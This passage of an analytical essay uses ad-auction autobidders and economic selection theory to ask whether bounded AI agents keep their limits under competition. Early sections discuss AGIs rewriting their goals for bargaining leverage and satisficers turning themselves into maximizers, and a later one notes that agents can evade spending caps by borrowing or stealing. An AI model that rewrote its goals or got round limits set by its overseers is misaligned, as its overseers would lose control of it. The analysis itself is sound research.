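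Their exceptions arise when other agents can see what an AGI wants and treat it accordingly. Suppose the AGI promises Alice a reward for helping it. Once she has helped, the AGI would only lose by rewarding her, so she doesn't believe the promise and doesn't help. If the AGI can visibly change its goals so that it would hate to break its word, Alice will help, and the AGI is better off even by its original goals. Similar reasoning applies to threats and bargaining. An agent that would truly rather get nothing than accept less than $80 of a $100 prize will often get its $80, unless it meets another agent of the same kind.

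Fierce competition takes this much further. Miller and his co-authors call an environment hyper-competitive when many AGIs compete for resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind nearby rivals is fatal, all of them have the same technology, and they don't coordinate to reduce the competition. In their simplest model, each AGI meets another at random every day and plays a game in which both can gain by cooperating. An AGI can get the other to cooperate only by showing, through its goals, that it will cooperate if the other does.

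Let p be the share of an AGI's goals devoted to influencing other agents in this way, and let 1 − p be the share left for whatever it originally wanted. A higher p brings in more resources, so an AGI with p at 50% loses to one at 51%, which loses to one at 52%, and among the survivors p approaches 100%. Almost nothing is left of the original goal, though it probably never disappears completely, because an AGI that started out wanting paperclips would agree only to changes that it expected to yield more of them. Miller and colleagues compare this to perfect competition in economics, where firms compete away all their profits.

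The AGIs would all be better off if they agreed to a maximum for p. Miller and colleagues think such an agreement is possible but fragile, because an AGI might secretly change its goals in a way that only one neighbor could see.

Autobidders are very different from the agents in this model. An autobidder that loses one auction bids in the next, its rivals can't inspect its limits, and it can't rewrite its goal. The model's case against limits is also weaker than its conclusion suggests. Agents in the model win by influencing others, partly through being unable to break a promise. That inability is a limit, and it survives because partners can see and reward it. To that extent, the paper supports the argument that predictable agents make better trading partners, although by the same logic, agents that are good at blackmail also benefit.

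### Whether an agent can have enough

The predictable partner in that argument was a homeostatic agent, which acts only to end a shortage. Critics in online discussions of the argument doubted that such an agent could be both powerful and content.

One critic asked whether a bounded agent would also try to make future shortages less likely. The critic argued that an agent that did would never finish its work and would really be a maximizer, while one that didn't would probably be weak, because power consists largely of steering distant parts of the world toward a chosen state. A careful designer might combine brilliant planning with modest aims. The critic argued that crude selection would not, because it could not build up long-range planning skills in agents without long-range aims.

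The defender replied that an agent can act when it predicts a shortage and stop once the prediction is back within an acceptable range. It would then reduce future risks without trying to drive them to zero, and its other needs would compete for its attention. Human beings seem to be capable agents of roughly this sort, and nobody designed them. The critic answered that people do pursue money, power and security very hard, and that people who don't pursue them accomplish little. The defender conceded that certain corporations seek resources without ever wanting them less. This concession makes it harder to use autobidders as evidence, because corporations often own them.

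Other critics thought known needs make an agent easy to exploit. An enemy can tamper with the things the agent tries to keep steady, or with the signals it uses to measure them. The defender pointed out that a maximizer can be exploited the same way wherever its picture of the world is wrong. That is true, but the critics had a good answer, which was that if others can easily predict what an agent will do, they can also list its weaknesses. An ad budget has this drawback. A rival that learned when a shop's daily budget usually ran out could bid up the shop's prices in the morning and face less competition in the afternoon. The rival would have to know or guess the budget, and it would risk winning some overpriced clicks itself.

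The simplest objection was that if many different agents exist, the ones still around later will be the ones that tried to survive. Developers can decide which agents exist while they stay united, but if they compete and agents can modify themselves, evolutionary selection determines which ones remain. The defender agreed that survivors will try to survive, but asked why an agent that must also spend resources on getting an endless supply of something else should outlast one that just maintains the conditions for its own survival. On this view, the argument from survival counts against agents with pointless ambitions as much as against agents with modest ones. None of the critics fully answered this, and Hendrycks's remark about the paperclip maximizer supports the defender's point.

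An older argument concerns satisficers, agents that look for an outcome that is good enough instead of the best one. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level, such as an expected nine paperclips, which a 90% chance of making ten would provide. Armstrong points out that a maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, whereas a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so having a maximizer with the same utility function leads to an expected utility at least as high. For a satisficer that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer may be the easiest way to reach its target, so it has no reason to avoid the change and often has a reason to make it.

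A reader supplied an example in which a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight. If it wins, it is offered nine, and if it turns those down, it gets ten. The satisficer can predict that it will accept the nine, so its expected prize is (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is below its target. A maximizer would turn down the nine, so its expected prize is (8 + 10) / 2 = 9. The satisficer can meet its target only by turning itself into a maximizer before the game starts.

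The main objection is that Armstrong has left the limit outside the agent's utility function. The agent still prefers more paperclips, and a separate rule determines when it stops. If the utility function itself stops rising at nine paperclips, the agent gains nothing by changing itself to want more. If utility falls again above eleven, the agent has a reason to stay as it is. Armstrong replies that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and he and the objector agree that the rest of their dispute is about words.

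The bounded version has its own problems. It might count its nine paperclips forever to become ever more certain that they are all there, or build a helper with no limits and fail to switch it off. Still, an agent has no reason to remove a limit that is part of its goal, whereas a limit imposed from outside lasts only until the agent can get around it.

### Why autobidders keep their limits, on this view

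An autobidder's limits are of the second kind. Its goal is more sales, and the budget constrains that goal. In the earlier example, the shoe shop's autobidder won 150 sales with $1,000, and another $1,500 would have bought 100 more, so a higher budget would serve its goal better. It doesn't raise the budget because it can only place bids.

People who think competition strips limits away should say that autobidders have lasted because something outside the competition protects their limits. The advertiser sets the budget and keeps the proceeds, so an autobidder can't use its winnings to grow. The platform enforces the budget. The Price equation separates the effect of selection from changes made in copying. Here somebody restores the limit in every copy, so it hardly matters whether selection would have favored a looser one. On this view, the survival of autobidders is poor evidence that limits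 help agents compete without such protection.

This explanation works well for the software but less well for its owners. Advertisers compete, and they can loosen a budget or a cost target whenever they like. If they keep the limits because the limits make them money, then the limits are competitive, and the defenders of bounded agents are right on this point. If they keep them out of habit or caution, rivals with looser limits should be gaining on them, unless competition penalizes such mistakes only weakly. Economic theories about which firms survive bear on that question. Competition might also change the size of a limit without removing it. A growing shop can raise its monthly budget from $1,000 to $100,000, and its autobidder is still a bounded agent in the formal sense.

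The view would also become impossible to refute if its proponents counted every surviving limit as protected from outside. To avoid this, they have to say beforehand what counts as protection and predict that limits will erode without it. Agents that keep what they earn, can change their own settings and are copied when they succeed would be a natural test. Researchers have begun to run experiments in which language-model agents evolve under market pressure.

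## What a budget or a cost target costs the bidder

A limit that doesn't disadvantage a bidder can survive any amount of competition, so we can't learn from its survival whether limits that do would survive. To use autobidders as evidence for bounded agents, we therefore have to know how much their limits disadvantage them. A cost target often disadvantages a bidder less than it seems to, and can even make it bid more aggressively than a bidder with no limits.

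### One market and several bidders

Suppose a conversion is worth $10 to an advertiser, and 100 conversions are for sale at $4 each and another 50 at $16 each. A profit maximizer buys only the 100 cheap ones, spending $400 and making a $600 profit.

With a target CPA of $8 and no budget cap, the same advertiser's autobidder buys all 150 conversions for $1,200, because their average cost is exactly $8. These include the 50 conversions that the profit maximizer gave up. Although the target is $2 below what a conversion is worth, the advertiser loses $6 on each of those 50 and ends the day with a profit of $300.

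A budget of $400 puts this right. The autobidder then buys only the 100 cheap conversions, and the advertiser earns $600 again. Other limits give other results:

| Bidder | Conversions | Spending | Advertiser's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximizer, no limits | 100 | $400 | $600 |
| Value maximizer, $8 target | 150 | $1,200 | $300 |
| Value maximizer, $8 target and $800 budget | 125 | $800 | $450 |
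| Value maximizer, $400 budget | 100 | $400 | $600 |
| Value maximizer, $200 budget | 50 | $200 | $300 |
| Bidder that stops at 60 conversions | 60 | $240 | $360 |

Whether a limit is a handicap depends on whether one measures conversions or the owner's profit. A limit can never increase a value maximizer's conversions, because anything the bidder can buy with the limit it could also buy without it. The $400 budget cuts its conversions from 150 to 100, but adding that budget to the $8 target raises the owner's profit by $300 a day. The budget would therefore be a disadvantage in a market that rewards size and an advantage in one that rewards profit.

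### Why a target on the average loosens single bids

The advertiser overpays because the target limits only the average cost of a conversion. If the advertiser could cap every purchase at $8, the autobidder would not buy the $16 conversions and the advertiser would earn $600. With a cap on the average, each $4 conversion leaves $4 of slack, which the autobidder spends on conversions that lose money.

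*GSP* (2017), a paper by Wilkens and colleagues named after the generalized second-price rule used in search auctions, finds that a strict enough limit on each purchase makes nearly any advertiser look like a value maximizer. Suppose the top position on a page is worth $10 to an advertiser and a lower one $1, and the advertiser refuses to pay more than half of what a position is worth. At any price it would accept, it gains at least $5 from the top position and at most $1 from the lower one, so it always prefers the top position.

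The general rule for limits on the average appears in a paper by Jiang and Skoulakis (2026), *Revenue Guarantee of Anonymous Pricing for Mixed Bidders*. Suppose a seller offers ads at a fixed price p, and each ad's value v to the bidder varies. A profit maximizer buys whenever v is at least p. A value maximizer that needs γ dollars of value per dollar spent buys whenever v is at least some threshold τ, which it sets as low as the limit allows:

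average of v over all ads with v ≥ τ = γ × p

Suppose ad values are spread evenly between $0 and $10, the price is $6, and γ is 1, so the bidder only has to break even overall. The profit maximizer buys the 40% of ads worth $6 or more and makes an average profit of $2 on each. The value maximizer's threshold is $2, because ads worth between $2 and $10 average $6. It buys 80% of the ads and makes no profit overall.

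Jiang and Skoulakis also prove that, at posted prices, any such value maximizer buys exactly as often as a profit maximizer whose values are distributed differently. In this example, the equivalent profit maximizer has values between $5 and $10. A seller who saw only the purchases could not tell whether the bidder had a cost target or had no limits and valued the ads more highly.

A stricter target can put a bidder at a disadvantage. If γ is 2 and the price is $4, the threshold rises to $6, and the value maximizer turns down ads worth $5 that a profit maximizer would buy. At a price of $3, the threshold is only $2, and the value maximizer again buys ads worth less than their price. In the market with 150 conversions, a bidder with a target of $3.90 would win nothing. The same target can make a bidder buy too little at one price and too much at another, so a count of campaigns with cost targets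 doesn't show how many of those targets hurt the bidder. Without that information, we can learn very little about modest agents from the survival of these campaigns.

### What a budget tests

A budget is a better test, because it can only reduce what a bidder buys at given prices. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017), by Conitzer and colleagues, describes how a profit maximizer with a budget should shop when prices are fixed. The bidder buys in order of value per dollar until it runs out of money or reaches items that cost more than they are worth. If the money runs out first, it buys what a value maximizer with the same budget would buy. The two bidders' purchases differ only when the profit maximizer stops with money left.

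In the example, a $400 budget costs a profit maximizer nothing, since it would have spent $400 anyway. A $200 budget costs it $300 in profit and leaves 50 cheap conversions for a rival. If campaigns with budgets that tight held their own for years against rivals that could buy everything worth buying, that would be good evidence that a costly bound can survive. (Some owners may choose tight budgets for strategic reasons, which would make the budgets less costly than they look.)

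Some evidence suggests that tight budgets make real autobidders more selective. According to Google, some budget-limited campaigns with cost targets were beating those targets before the August 2026 change. *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports data from the advertising firm smec on campaigns that had been bringing in about 20% more sales per dollar than their targets. That surplus disappeared within three weeks. At one British homeware retailer, the cost of a click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week. We would expect these changes if the budget had been keeping the software to cheaper auctions, but prices also tend to rise in autumn and the data come from one firm.

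The episode also shows that a budget and a cost target together can cost an advertiser more than textbook theory predicts. An autobidder with a $400 budget and a target of $8 per conversion should buy the cheapest conversions available, which would get it 100. If it instead spends the $400 at an average of $8 per conversion, it gets only 50, and the advertiser's profit falls from $600 to $100.

Even a budget that makes the bidder give up value tests only a limit on the size of the operation, because the bidder's goal stays the same. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) points out that advertisers often fix a budget first and then seek as much coverage or impact as it will buy. A tighter budget also increases what the bidder would gain by exceeding it. With $200 to spend, another dollar would buy a quarter of a conversion, worth $2.50 to the owner, while with $400 it would buy a sixteenth,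 worth about 63 cents.

The last bidder in the table has a different kind of limit. It stops at 60 conversions even though more are available at $4 each, which costs its owner $240 in profit. Even with a $400 budget, it would leave $160 unspent. Advertisers usually can't set this kind of limit on an autobidder, so the ad market doesn't show how agents that stop once they have enough perform against agents that keep buying.

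### Markets that mix the two kinds of bidder

If value maximizers overpay, they might crowd out profit maximizers by winning more auctions, or lose to them by wasting money. The theory of mixed markets does not settle which would happen, because it addresses a different question.

*Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World*, by Deng, Mao and colleagues, gives the main result, which concerns the price of anarchy. This is the total value bidders get in the worst equilibrium divided by the most they could get from a perfect allocation of the ads. In first-price auctions it is about 0.865 when all bidders are profit maximizers, 0.5 when all are value maximizers with cost targets, and about 0.457 when the market has both, which is the 46% floor mentioned earlier. In second-price auctions the figure for mixed markets stays at 0.5, as long as bidders avoid plainly foolish bids.

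The worst case can occur with only two bidders and two ads. In round dollars, a profit maximizer values only the first ad, at $100, and a value maximizer values only the second, at $55.

1. The value maximizer wins its own ad for free. Its cost target requires only that it break even, so it now has $55 of slack.
2. It uses the slack to bid on the $100 ad, which is worthless to it. It bids zero 16% of the time and otherwise picks a random amount up to $84, which costs it $55 on average.
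3. It chooses the odds so that the profit maximizer can expect about $16 of profit from any bid between zero and $84. Higher bids win more often but cost more.
4. The profit maximizer therefore has no reason to bid above zero. Ties go to the bidder with the higher value, so it gets its ad 16% of the time.

Together, the bidders get an average of $16 + $55 = $71 of value out of a possible $155, or about 46%. The value maximizer neither gains nor loses by bidding on an ad it has no use for, because payments don't count in its goal while it stays within its target. This can still be an equilibrium, which only requires that neither bidder can do better by bidding differently. The example shows how bad the outcome can be, but it doesn't predict what usually happens.

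The value maximizer wins one ad every time and the other 84% of the time, and it gets more than three times as much value as the profit maximizer. But it pays $55 for $55 of value, so its owner makes nothing, while the profit maximizer's owner makes $16. The price of anarchy reflects only the total value the bidders received, which was $71 of a possible $155. It doesn't depend on which bidder received the value or what each paid, so it could be the same in a market where value maximizers were taking over as in one where they were going broke.

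Deng and colleagues attribute the inefficiency mainly to value maximizers that bid more than an ad is worth to them. If all bidders were value maximizers and none could overbid, each would bid its value and every ad would go to the bidder that valued it most. This fits the earlier comparison, where waste was possible under a limit on the average but not under a limit on each purchase.

Profit maximizers contribute to the loss too. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to bidders who weight each dollar spent between 0 (a pure value maximizer) and 1 (a pure profit maximizer). The guarantee stays at one half until some bidder's weight exceeds 0.79, then declines toward 0.457 as that weight approaches 1. The result also covers bidders who learn from past auctions, even if their bids never settle.

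### Who gains market share

No study seems to have measured how value maximizers and profit maximizers divide an ad market over time. In the closest result from auction theory, *Individual Welfare Guarantees in the Autobidding World with Machine-learned Advice* (2022) proves that a single autobidder wins at least a certain value, which rises with its bid multiplier. A cost target lets the bidder grow by taking a loss on some auctions. However, if the seller sets a suitable minimum price for each bidder, the target also stops the bidder from taking the whole market, because a bidder that tried to win everything would pay too much to meet it.

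Economists have studied a similar contest between firms that sell products. Brady (2025), in *Sales or Profits?*, models two firms that make the same product and choose how much to produce. One may maximize profit while the other maximizes sales revenue, ignoring costs. Take a case where the price is $25 minus the total number of units sold. Brady's formulas then give these profits:

| Cost per unit | Both maximize profit | Profit maximizer against a sales maximizer | Sales maximizer against a profit maximizer | Both maximize sales |
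|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $40.1 each | $18.8 | $44.8 | $19.4 each |
| $9 | $28.4 each | $5.4 | $26.4 | −$5.6 each |

When a sales maximizer competes with a profit maximizer, the sales maximizer has about 70% of the market at a cost of $6 and 83% at a cost of $9. It also earns more than its rival in both cases, because the firms have the same price and costs and it sells more. The profit maximizer holds back its output because producing more would lower the price further. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, a 1987 paper by Fershtman and Judd, concluded more generally that owners can gain by giving managers a goal other than profit if competitors react in a way that helps the owners.

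However, a firm can beat its rival and still earn less than it could have. At a cost of $9, a firm facing a profit maximizer earns $26.4 by maximizing sales and would have earned $28.4 by maximizing profit. At $6, maximizing sales is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both do it, and each earns less than half of what it would have earned if both had maximized profit.

Brady's sales maximizer sells its extra units at the same price as the rest, and in these mixed markets that price is above cost. But in an ad auction, the autobidder with the $8 target pays $16 for each extra conversion, and its cheap conversions don't become any cheaper as a result. It can gain share, but the gain will pay for itself only if the lost auctions hurt its rival enough to change what the rival does. Brady's model is also an awkward precedent for defenders of bounded agents, because its sales maximizer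 has no limit on costs and ignores them, yet takes most of the market from a firm that takes costs into account.

### A hard cap as a safety measure

The defenders can reply that, regardless of who wins, a hard cap on spending limits what a mistake can cost, however hard the agent maximizes beneath it. An agent with a $400 cap cannot spend more than $400, and this holds even if nobody has made the agent modest or understands its plans.

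Budgets in ad auctions come close to this ideal, but cost targets are harder to guarantee. One bidding method that Aggarwal and colleagues describe can exceed its cost target by an amount that grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of auctions. A refined version stays within both the budget and the cost target.

A budget also limits spending when the software's conversion data is wrong. Suppose a fault in the advertiser's website reports every sale twice. An autobidder with an $8 target that buys all 150 conversions for $1,200 now records 300 conversions at $4 each. Because $4 is below its target, it will keep bidding until the true average reaches $16. The $400 budget still holds, because tracking spending doesn't require estimating conversions.

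Such a cap may also cost the bidder nothing on an ordinary day. The profit maximizer in the example spends only $400, so a $500 cap doesn't reduce its profit. If a fault leads it to value each conversion at $100, it will try to buy all 150 for $1,200, and the cap will stop it at $500. Competitors gain little by removing a cap that almost never binds, which is a reason to expect such caps to last. That is good for safety, but it is poor evidence about limits that do reduce profit.

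A spending cap limits harm only to the extent that the harm depends on spending. An autobidder with a $400 budget can waste at most $400, but an agent that can also send email or edit a company's website can do far more damage without spending anything. An agent that can borrow, earn or steal money has the most to gain from doing so when its cap is tight.

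## What competition selects for in ad auctions

When a shop's ads lose money for a month, the owner will probably lower the cost target, cut the budget or pause the campaign. The autobidder stays in use, with new settings for this shop and as before for thousands of other advertisers. Yet both the hopeful and the pessimistic arguments about bounded agents assume that competition removes the worse kind of agent. Before using ad auctions as evidence for either side, we need to know what competition removes there.

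### Algorithms, settings and businesses

Competition acts on the bidding algorithm, on the advertiser's settings and on the business that pays for the ads.

| What varies | Who or what selects | What happens to a loser |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding algorithms | The platform's engineers | They replace it for many advertisers at once |
| Budgets and cost targets | The advertiser | The advertiser changes them |
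| Businesses | Profit and loss | The business shrinks or closes |

When one shop outbids another on Google, the same software has often bid for both, so the auction result doesn't determine which algorithm survives. Engineers decide when to change the software, as Google's did for budget-limited campaigns in August 2026, and they may keep a version partly because it suits the platform.

Settings change much faster than businesses come and go, because an advertiser can edit them the same day. Businesses also come and go for many reasons besides advertising. A shop with excellent ads can still close because of its rent. The closest thing in this market to the death of a bidder is a shop closing, because its settings disappear with it.

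None of these processes clearly selects between bounded and unbounded bidders, since nearly every rival has a budget too. An advertiser could enter a budget far larger than it expected to spend, but it would soon be billed for whatever the bidder spent. If hardly anyone runs an unlimited bidder for long, we can't tell from the absence of such bidders how well they would have done.

### Why survivors might look like profit maximizers

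Economists have argued since the 1950s about what competition does to firms with the wrong goals. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) defended the assumption that firms maximize profit without supposing that managers calculate the maximum. He argued that a business that happens to act as a profit maximizer will prosper and gain the resources to expand, while one that doesn't will lose resources and can last only while outsiders put money in. On this argument, the surviving firms eventually behave as if they maximized profit, whether or not their managers are trying to.

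If Friedman is right, advertisers will keep the limits that raise their profits and lose the others. His argument holds only if owners reinvest profits to grow their businesses, and if ads matter enough to a business that bad settings noticeably slow its growth.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had made a weaker claim three years earlier. He pointed out that survival requires positive profits, not maximum profits, and that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. In one of his illustrations, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, and just one road has gas stations. Soon the only travelers still driving are those who happened to pick that road.

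On Alchian's account, a poor setting can last a long time. In the earlier market with 150 conversions for sale, the advertiser with an $8 cost target made $300 a day when it could have made $600. If its rivals make $250, they won't drive it out of the market. And competition can't select the better setting if none of them has tried it.

Alchian also warned against treating long survival as evidence of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair playing until its two players are even again. After ten years, more than a hundred pairs would still be playing, through luck alone. With millions of advertisers, some bad settings will also last for years by luck.

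Other practices will last because people copy them. Firms that can't work out the best policy imitate what successful firms seem to have in common, and Alchian lists "proper" advertising policy among the conventions that spread this way. Advertisers can experiment more cheaply than many firms can. But Alchian notes that trial and error leads to the best policy only if the results of different trials are comparable, and a changing environment makes them hard to compare. If a shop raises its cost target in November and sells more, the increase may be due to Christmas demand rather than the new target.

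### When profit maximizers die out

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Friedman's. In their model, a firm has a stock of capital and random earnings with mean m per year and variance s. The owner decides how much to pay out, and the firm goes bankrupt if its capital falls to zero. Profit means the expected value of future payouts, with later ones discounted.

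Dutta and Radner prove that a profit-maximizing owner pays out nothing until the firm's capital reaches a certain level, and then pays out everything above it. Beyond that level, an extra dollar is worth more to the owner as a payout than as insurance against losses. Because the firm's reserves never grow past that level, a long enough run of losses eventually exhausts them, so the firm fails with probability one and the expected time until it fails is finite.

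A more cautious owner can do better at surviving. In the simplest case, where m and s are fixed, suppose the firm starts with capital y and pays out a steady amount w per year, which is less than m. Its chance of never going bankrupt is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s)

Suppose a shop has $200,000 in reserve and earns $100,000 in an average year, with a standard deviation of $100,000. If the owner takes out $50,000 a year, the shop has an 86% chance of lasting forever. If the owner takes out $90,000, the chance falls to 33%, and at $100,000 it is zero.

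Cautious firms still have to attract investors, who care only about returns. Dutta and Radner show that some can do so if firms differ in productivity, because an unusually productive firm can pay investors the going rate without maximizing profit. New profit maximizers keep entering the market and failing, while the cautious survivors accumulate. After a long time, practically all surviving firms are ones that didn't maximize profit.

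Competition here rewards a limit on what owners take out of the business, not on what they spend on ads. A shop could follow the cautious payout policy with any kind of autobidder. An ad budget would help a shop survive in this model only if it made earnings steadier without reducing their average too much. Suppose a tighter budget cut the shop's average earnings to $90,000 but halved the variance. With payouts of $50,000, the chance of lasting forever would rise from 86% to 96%. It would take data from real shops to tell whether tighter ad budgets steady earnings that much.

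The result also depends on differences between firms that rivals can't immediately copy. If everyone could copy the most productive firm immediately and without limit, investors would fund only profit maximizers, and Dutta and Radner accept that Friedman's argument would then hold. Autobidding moves markets slightly in this direction because a platform supplies the same bidding software to every shop. But shops still differ in their products, brands and costs.

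Whether market selection favors profit maximizers depends on the model. *Optimality and natural selection in markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) found that it does, although the markets it modeled don't behave in the long run as standard equilibrium theory predicts. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* showed that a firm with market power may outlast profit maximizers through spite, giving up some profit, and with it some of its own chance of survival, to hurt its rivals more. An advertiser might do this by bidding up the price of a rival's clicks until the rival's budget runs out. We therefore can't assume that a limit that has survived is the most profitable one, or that a profitable limit will survive.

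### Owners who ask for something other than profit

An advertiser that cares only about profit usually gives its autobidder another goal, such as conversions within a budget. Owners sometimes have a strategic reason to do this. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd describe two firms whose owners each tell a manager to maximize

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

The managers learn each other's instructions and then decide how much to produce.

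In Brady's example, two firms make units for $9 each and sell them at a price of $25 minus the total number sold. If both managers maximize profit, each firm earns $28.4. If one owner lowers α to 0.56, that firm's manager produces more, the other manager cuts back in response, and the first firm earns $32 while its rival earns $16. This partial change of goal raises the firm's profit, whereas ignoring costs altogether reduced it to $26.4 against a profit maximizer. But the second owner can also lower α. In equilibrium both set it to about 0.64, and each firm earns $20.5, less than if both managers had maximized profit.

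This depends heavily on the kind of competition. If the firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that owners penalize sales instead, which raises both firms' prices. Sklivas (1987) reports the same contrast. The incentive to reward sales also fades as the number of firms grows. With 100 firms in the example, each owner would set α to about 0.98, which is almost pure profit maximization.

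This theory fits ad auctions poorly. Many advertisers may bid on a popular search, and they can't see one another's settings, although they might infer something from prices over time. Most advertisers probably ask for conversions because they are easy to count, not to make a rival back down. The theory is more plausible where two or three large advertisers meet in the same auctions for years. Even there, it explains why an owner would give its software an aggressive goal, but not why the owner would remove the budget.

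### How pressure reaches the limits

Competition affects an autobidder's limits through the advertiser, who may respond by tightening them. Suppose a conversion is worth $10 to an advertiser, and it enters that amount as its cost target in the market where 100 conversions cost $4 each and another 50 cost $16 each. The autobidder buys all 150 at an average of $8, for a profit of $300. With a $4 target, it buys only the 100 cheaper ones, and the profit doubles to $600. An advertiser with thin margins has a strong reason to discover this and no reason to remove the target. If it were instead limited by a $200 budget, the same pressure would lead it to raise the budget to $400, but it would gain nothing by raising it further.

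Budgets can also hold down prices, so even an advertiser with plenty of money may choose to set one. Feng and colleagues model this as a two-layer game. Advertisers choose budgets and maximum bids, anticipating the equilibrium their autobidders will then reach in first-price auctions.

Suppose two shops want the same supply of ads. The whole supply is worth $1,000 to each, and neither is short of money.

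- With no budgets, and maximum bids equal to what the ads are worth, the autobidders push the price of the whole supply up to $1,000. Neither shop makes a profit.
- With a budget of $250 each, the price is only $500. Each shop gets half the ads, worth $500, and makes a profit of $250. Neither can do better by changing only its own instructions.
- If one shop then removes its budget, its software pushes the price back up to $1,000. It wins at least three quarters of the ads, and its profit falls to zero.

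The unlimited bidder takes most of the market from the bounded one but leaves its own owner $250 worse off, which gives the owner a reason to put the budget back. Capturing the last part of a market can also be very expensive. In another example by Feng and colleagues, two advertisers without maximum bids divide the ads in proportion to their budgets. An advertiser whose rival spends $1 must spend $9 to win 90% of the ads and $99 to win 99%.

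Competing shops may still fail to find the profitable budgets. If each has set a budget of $1,000, the price is $1,000, and neither can lower it by cutting its own budget, because the other's software would still bid $1,000. Both shops make nothing, and neither has a reason to change. Feng and colleagues also find equilibria in which some advertisers set no budget and rely on a high maximum bid, which keeps prices up.

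Even an advertiser whose money really is limited may gain by declaring less than it has. Suppose two shops have $200 each, and there are two streams of ads. Each shop values its preferred stream at $400 and the other at $200. If both declare their true budgets, each wins its preferred stream for $200. If one shop declares only $100, it still wins the same ads, for half the price. (Below $100, those ads would become a better bargain for the rival's software than the rival's own preferred stream.)

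The rival can cut its budget as well. Once both budgets are low enough, a shop gains by raising its budget again and buying some of the other stream. Feng and colleagues prove that no fixed pair of instructions is stable in this example, because at least one shop can always gain by changing its limits. A researcher who saw only a declared budget of $100 could not tell whether the shop was poor or was keeping prices down.

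### Whether to tell the software the truth

An advertiser may gain by misstating its limits even if its autobidder optimizes for exactly what the advertiser wants. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth examined this problem in 2023. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Liaw and Zhu, 2025) describes their model as one in which advertisers report their limits and the autobidders then bid until they reach equilibrium. The same reports can lead to several equilibria, some much better than others for a given advertiser. Changing a report changes which equilibria are possible, so a false limit might bring more conversions than the true one.

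Under the 2023 standard, an auction is truthful only if the worst equilibrium after an honest report is at least as good for the advertiser as the best equilibrium after any false one. Neither first-price nor second-price auctions meet this standard when advertisers have both cost targets and budgets. First-price auctions do meet it if each autobidder has to use a single multiplier, according to Feng and colleagues.

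An auction can fail the test even if lying is usually a bad idea, because one lucky outcome after a lie is enough. Liaw and Zhu therefore consider a risk-averse advertiser, which judges each report only by the worst equilibrium it could produce, and an optimistic one, which judges each report only by the best. In second-price auctions, neither type gains by reporting a stricter cost target than its true one if autobidders can set every bid separately. Liaw and Zhu prove the same result for markets with two advertisers when each autobidder uses one multiplier.

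These results are reassuring about cost targets but don't cover budgets. They also assume that the advertiser wants as many conversions as its true target allows. The advertiser in the earlier example wanted profit instead. It had a good reason to enter $4 when a conversion was worth $10, whatever its attitude to risk.

Bidding software that learns from experience gives its users another reason to misreport what an item is worth. Feng and colleagues summarize work on this by Kolumbus and Nisan. In one case, two users each report a value to an agent, and the agents learn over many auctions to favor bids that have done well. A person bidding directly in a second-price auction can do no better than bid the true value, but a user of a learning agent can gain by reporting a false one. The agents learn partly from the results of each other's bids, so a false report to one can change how the other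 bids and what the winner pays. In first-price auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that honest reports are an equilibrium for a broad class of learning methods.

In these models, the user is also a competitor and can rewrite the agent's goal. Competitive pressure that might have selected a different agent can instead lead the user to change the existing agent's instructions. A population of autobidders is therefore quite unlike a population of animals, which have no user to change their goals when they do poorly.

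### Better bidders and worse results

Advertisers have a reason to prefer software that wins more within the same limits. Deng, Mao and colleagues show in *Autobidder's Dilemma* (2024) that adopting such software can reduce the total value the market produces. They divide first-price auctions into groups and let each autobidder choose a separate multiplier for each group, so more groups allow more flexible bidding. For any fixed set of rival bids, a more flexible autobidder does at least as well as a less flexible one.

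The earlier example of two shops and two ads shows the problem. The first ad is worth $11 to shop A and $100 to shop B. The second is worth $90 to A and nothing to B. Each shop's total payments must not exceed the total value of the ads it wins.

In a first-price auction with one multiplier per bidder, A can't use a multiplier above 1, because it would pay more than its ads were worth. B wins the first ad by bidding close to its full value, A wins the second, and the total value is $190. If A can use a different multiplier for each ad, it bids a few cents for the second ad, where it has no competition, and slightly over $100 for the first. A then wins both ads while staying within its limit. The total value falls to $101, as it did under the second-price rule.

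Deng and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As autobidders gain more separate multipliers, the guaranteed share of the best possible value falls or stays the same. The guarantee is better when every bidder accounts for a substantial part of the value in each group, because each bidder can then win few ads for almost nothing. These results are consistent with earlier empirical work in which more flexible bidding was associated with lower total value.

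They compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each prisoner makes the choice that is better for him and both end up worse off. The comparison is a little loose, since in the example A's software does better and only B's does worse. But no advertiser that wants more value within its limits would go back to the less flexible software. Competition can therefore make a market worse even while every budget and cost target stays in place. A platform could prevent this by allowing each bidder only one multiplier. In a market without a central operator, the competitors would have to agree on and enforce such a rule themselves.

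### Agents that can go bankrupt

An autobidder's owner takes its profits and absorbs its losses. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a market in which agents have their own accounts and are deleted when they run out of money. The agents all use the same language model, but each has its own instructions about when to act and what to do.

The agents work on a task in steps. At each step, those whose instructions fit the situation bid in an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and receives any reward that the step earns. For example, an agent that bids 3, earns no reward, and then receives 5 from the next agent gains 2. This lets agents profit from useful early work, such as planning, even though the reward comes only at the end.

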